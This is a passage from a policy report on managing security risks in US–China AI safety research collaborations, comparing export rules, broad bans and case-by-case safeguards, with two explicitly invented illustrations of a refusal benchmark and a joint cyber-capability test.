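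Britain's export exemption is narrower than America's in one respect, because it covers basic scientific research but not work aimed mainly at a practical goal, while the American definition includes applied research. If a joint project to make self-driving cars harder to fool involved controlled technology, it could therefore qualify for the exemption in the United States but not in Britain.

In a 2024 recommendation on research security, the European Union's members asked governments and universities to assess each project's risks and take precautions in proportion to those risks. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't single out any country.

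### China's own limits

China's Data Security Law of 2021 and related regulations require Chinese partners to get official approval before sending "important data" abroad. Rules from 2024 made academic cooperation easier by exempting data that contains neither important data nor personal information. A set of invented test questions should normally be exempt, but records of how real people use a chatbot might not be.

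China also restricts technology exports, and in 2020 its government added some AI technologies to the restricted list, including systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. Chinese companies, like American ones, might therefore need permission to share a model or method.

Travel can also be an obstacle to joint research. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials were reportedly worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the US might detain them.

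These worries resemble the American ones. A Chinese scientist who works with an American university may be helping a foreign military, since the Pentagon funds much of the research there. Joseph Jewell, an assistant secretary at the Pentagon, praised seven of the audited universities for going beyond minimum compliance and said their commitment ensures that research "directly empowers the American warfighter". A Chinese security official could cite that remark as a reason to refuse a joint project.

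### Broad bans or case-by-case review?

Supporters of broad bans argue that case-by-case review fails because universities can't see a partner's military ties. They can point to the House committee's findings on Pentagon-funded papers, and to the 22 of 51 known PLA suppliers that screening by ASPI's high-risk ratings would have missed. NSF considers its current policies insufficient. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China argues in *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) that taxpayer-funded research must never benefit America's adversaries.

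A ban is also easier to apply. A small university may not employ anyone who can search Chinese procurement records, but it can look up a name on a list.

Opponents say that bans stop a great deal of useful work. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) cites a study in which researchers from the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed data from 8,575 tumours to find new targets for treatment. It says the SAFE Research Act would have barred their collaboration. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) warned that the bill didn't clearly define "affiliation", which could lead to biased enforcement and frighten scientists of Chinese descent away from legitimate work.

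Bans may also leave the United States knowing less about China. In a letter that AIP describes, two associations of American universities told Congress that Americans learn from joint projects where China is already ahead. American nuclear scientists learned a lot about China's weapons academy by working with it, which gives this argument some historical support. The argument is weaker where Chinese researchers publish everything, because Americans can read the papers.

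The same letter also says that federal agencies are losing many of the staff who carry out research security policy. This supports the other side, because case-by-case review could become slow or careless without them.

Chinese critics add that bans don't work. The Science and Technology Daily commentary cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, which found that joint papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024 while Chinese science continued to rise. But that overall rise doesn't show whether the PLA lost anything useful.

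Whether it is better to review joint projects or ban them depends on how much harm a bad project does compared with the good a useful one does. Suppose universities propose 100 projects, of which ten would help the PLA and the other 90 would be useful. Reviewers reject six of the ten, roughly the share of known suppliers that ASPI's high-risk ratings identified, and wrongly reject 18 of the 90. They let through 72 useful projects and four harmful ones. A ban would stop all 100, so it would be better only if the average harmful project did more than 18 times as much damage as the average useful project did good.

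That is plausible for projects that give a partner access to an unreleased model, but very hard to believe for tests of whether chatbots refuse to help with fraud. It would therefore make more sense to ban certain kinds of work than to ban all work with certain organisations. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends concentrating on risky technologies instead of university staff and partnerships. The partner still matters, because people can apply what they learn on a harmless topic to a military one.

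### Safeguards, one by one

Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these safeguards reduces the risk. But each is meant to block a particular way of helping the PLA, which shows where it should work and where it won't.

**Checking the laboratory** as well as the university can reveal a link to the military. The Pentagon sometimes lists a single centre, such as the one at Tsinghua (UC Irvine, 2025), so searching for the university's name isn't enough. Researchers should search procurement notices and lists of defence laboratories for the laboratory's Chinese name, and ask who pays its students. The Pentagon's definition of affiliation won't prompt them to ask about students.

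Checks on Chinese collaborators should rely on public sources, because hiring someone in China to make enquiries could put that person in danger. In 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates business partners. Even a thorough check will miss secret contracts and can't show where a student will work in five years.

**Publishing everything openly** stops the partner from gaining a lasting private advantage and helps keep the project within the export exemption. The partners should release their results promptly to keep any head start short. Publication does not address the skills people gain by working together, and it is the wrong choice for a result that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

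**Using only public models** keeps a company's unreleased systems out of the project. This safeguard works much better for interpretability projects than for robustness projects, where a military may want the method itself.

**Keeping elicitation methods separate** prevents the teams in a joint test from learning each other's techniques for getting better performance from a model. Both teams can run the shared test with the same simple, published instructions. Each can then repeat it privately with its best techniques and decide what, if anything, to tell the other. The shared scores will understate what the models can do, and if one team revealed a big unexplained improvement in its private score, the other would learn that a better technique exists.

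**Meeting in a third country**, such as Singapore, reduces the risk that one side will tamper with the equipment or copy files from the other's network. It may also make visas easier to get. But participants still take home what they learn, and Chinese officials can refuse to let Chinese participants travel. US controls can still apply when someone passes American technology to a Chinese citizen in Singapore, and a funder's conditions apply wherever the grant holder works.

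**Stop conditions** deal with changes after the project begins. Before starting, the partners could agree to pause if:

- a government adds the partner to a restricted list
- the laboratory wins a military contract
- the method improves a model's general performance by more than an agreed amount
- someone asks for data, code or access that the project doesn't need

The agreement should also name someone outside the project who can stop the work, since the researchers will usually want to finish. Shanghai Jiao Tong's listing in July 2026 shows that the first condition is realistic. Stopping the work can end access to computers and files but can't make anyone forget a technique, so the partners should do the least sensitive work first.

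### Illustration 1: a public test of refusals

*This project and its numbers are invented.* An American university and a civilian Chinese university write 500 questions in English and Mandarin about fraud, stolen data and fake medicines. They test whether open-weight models refuse to help, then publish the questions and results. Another department of the Chinese university has won two small PLA contracts.

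### Illustration 2: a joint cyber test

*This project and its numbers are also invented.* An American AI company and a Chinese research institute test the company's unreleased model on 60 private hacking tasks. Both teams see the tasks, the model's full answers and the tools that improve its score. Another team at the institute has worked for the PLA.

The table estimates each link in the chain from the project to the military, assuming the earlier links hold:

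| Link | Refusal test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who sees the work has a path to the PLA | 50% | 50% |
| The project yields something a military can use | 5% | 90% |
| The PLA can absorb it | 50% | 70% |
| The PLA wouldn't have had it anyway | 10% | 60% |
| **All four hold** | **about 1 in 800** | **about 1 in 5** |

The partners are equally likely to have a path to the PLA, so the large difference in risk comes entirely from the work. Military staff have little use for a list of questions about fake medicines, and similar lists are already public. The hacking tasks, answers and tools could help the PLA train or direct its own models, and the institute couldn't get them from a published paper.

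Checking the Chinese laboratory might halve the first figure for the refusal test, which would reduce the overall chance to 1 in 1,600. That reduction justifies an afternoon's work but not months of review. The partners should pay more attention to what the questions cover. If the Chinese team wanted to add questions about political dissent, the test could help a developer train models to censor. That would be a good reason to stop, even though it has little to do with the PLA.

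The cyber test needs a different design. Each side could test its own models with its own tasks and tell the other only whether a model had exceeded an agreed danger level. If this design cut the chance of a usable result to 20%, and the chance that the PLA would not otherwise have had it to 30%, the overall chance would be about 1 in 50. Each side might still learn how advanced the other's model was, and would have to take the other's reported result on trust.

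The funding rules don't match these differences in risk. If the Chinese university were on one of NSF's lists, an American team couldn't spend its NSF grant on the refusal test once the ban applied. A company that used its own money for the cyber test wouldn't have to meet NSF's conditions. Export law might still block the test, depending on how officials classified the model and whether the institute was on the Entity List.
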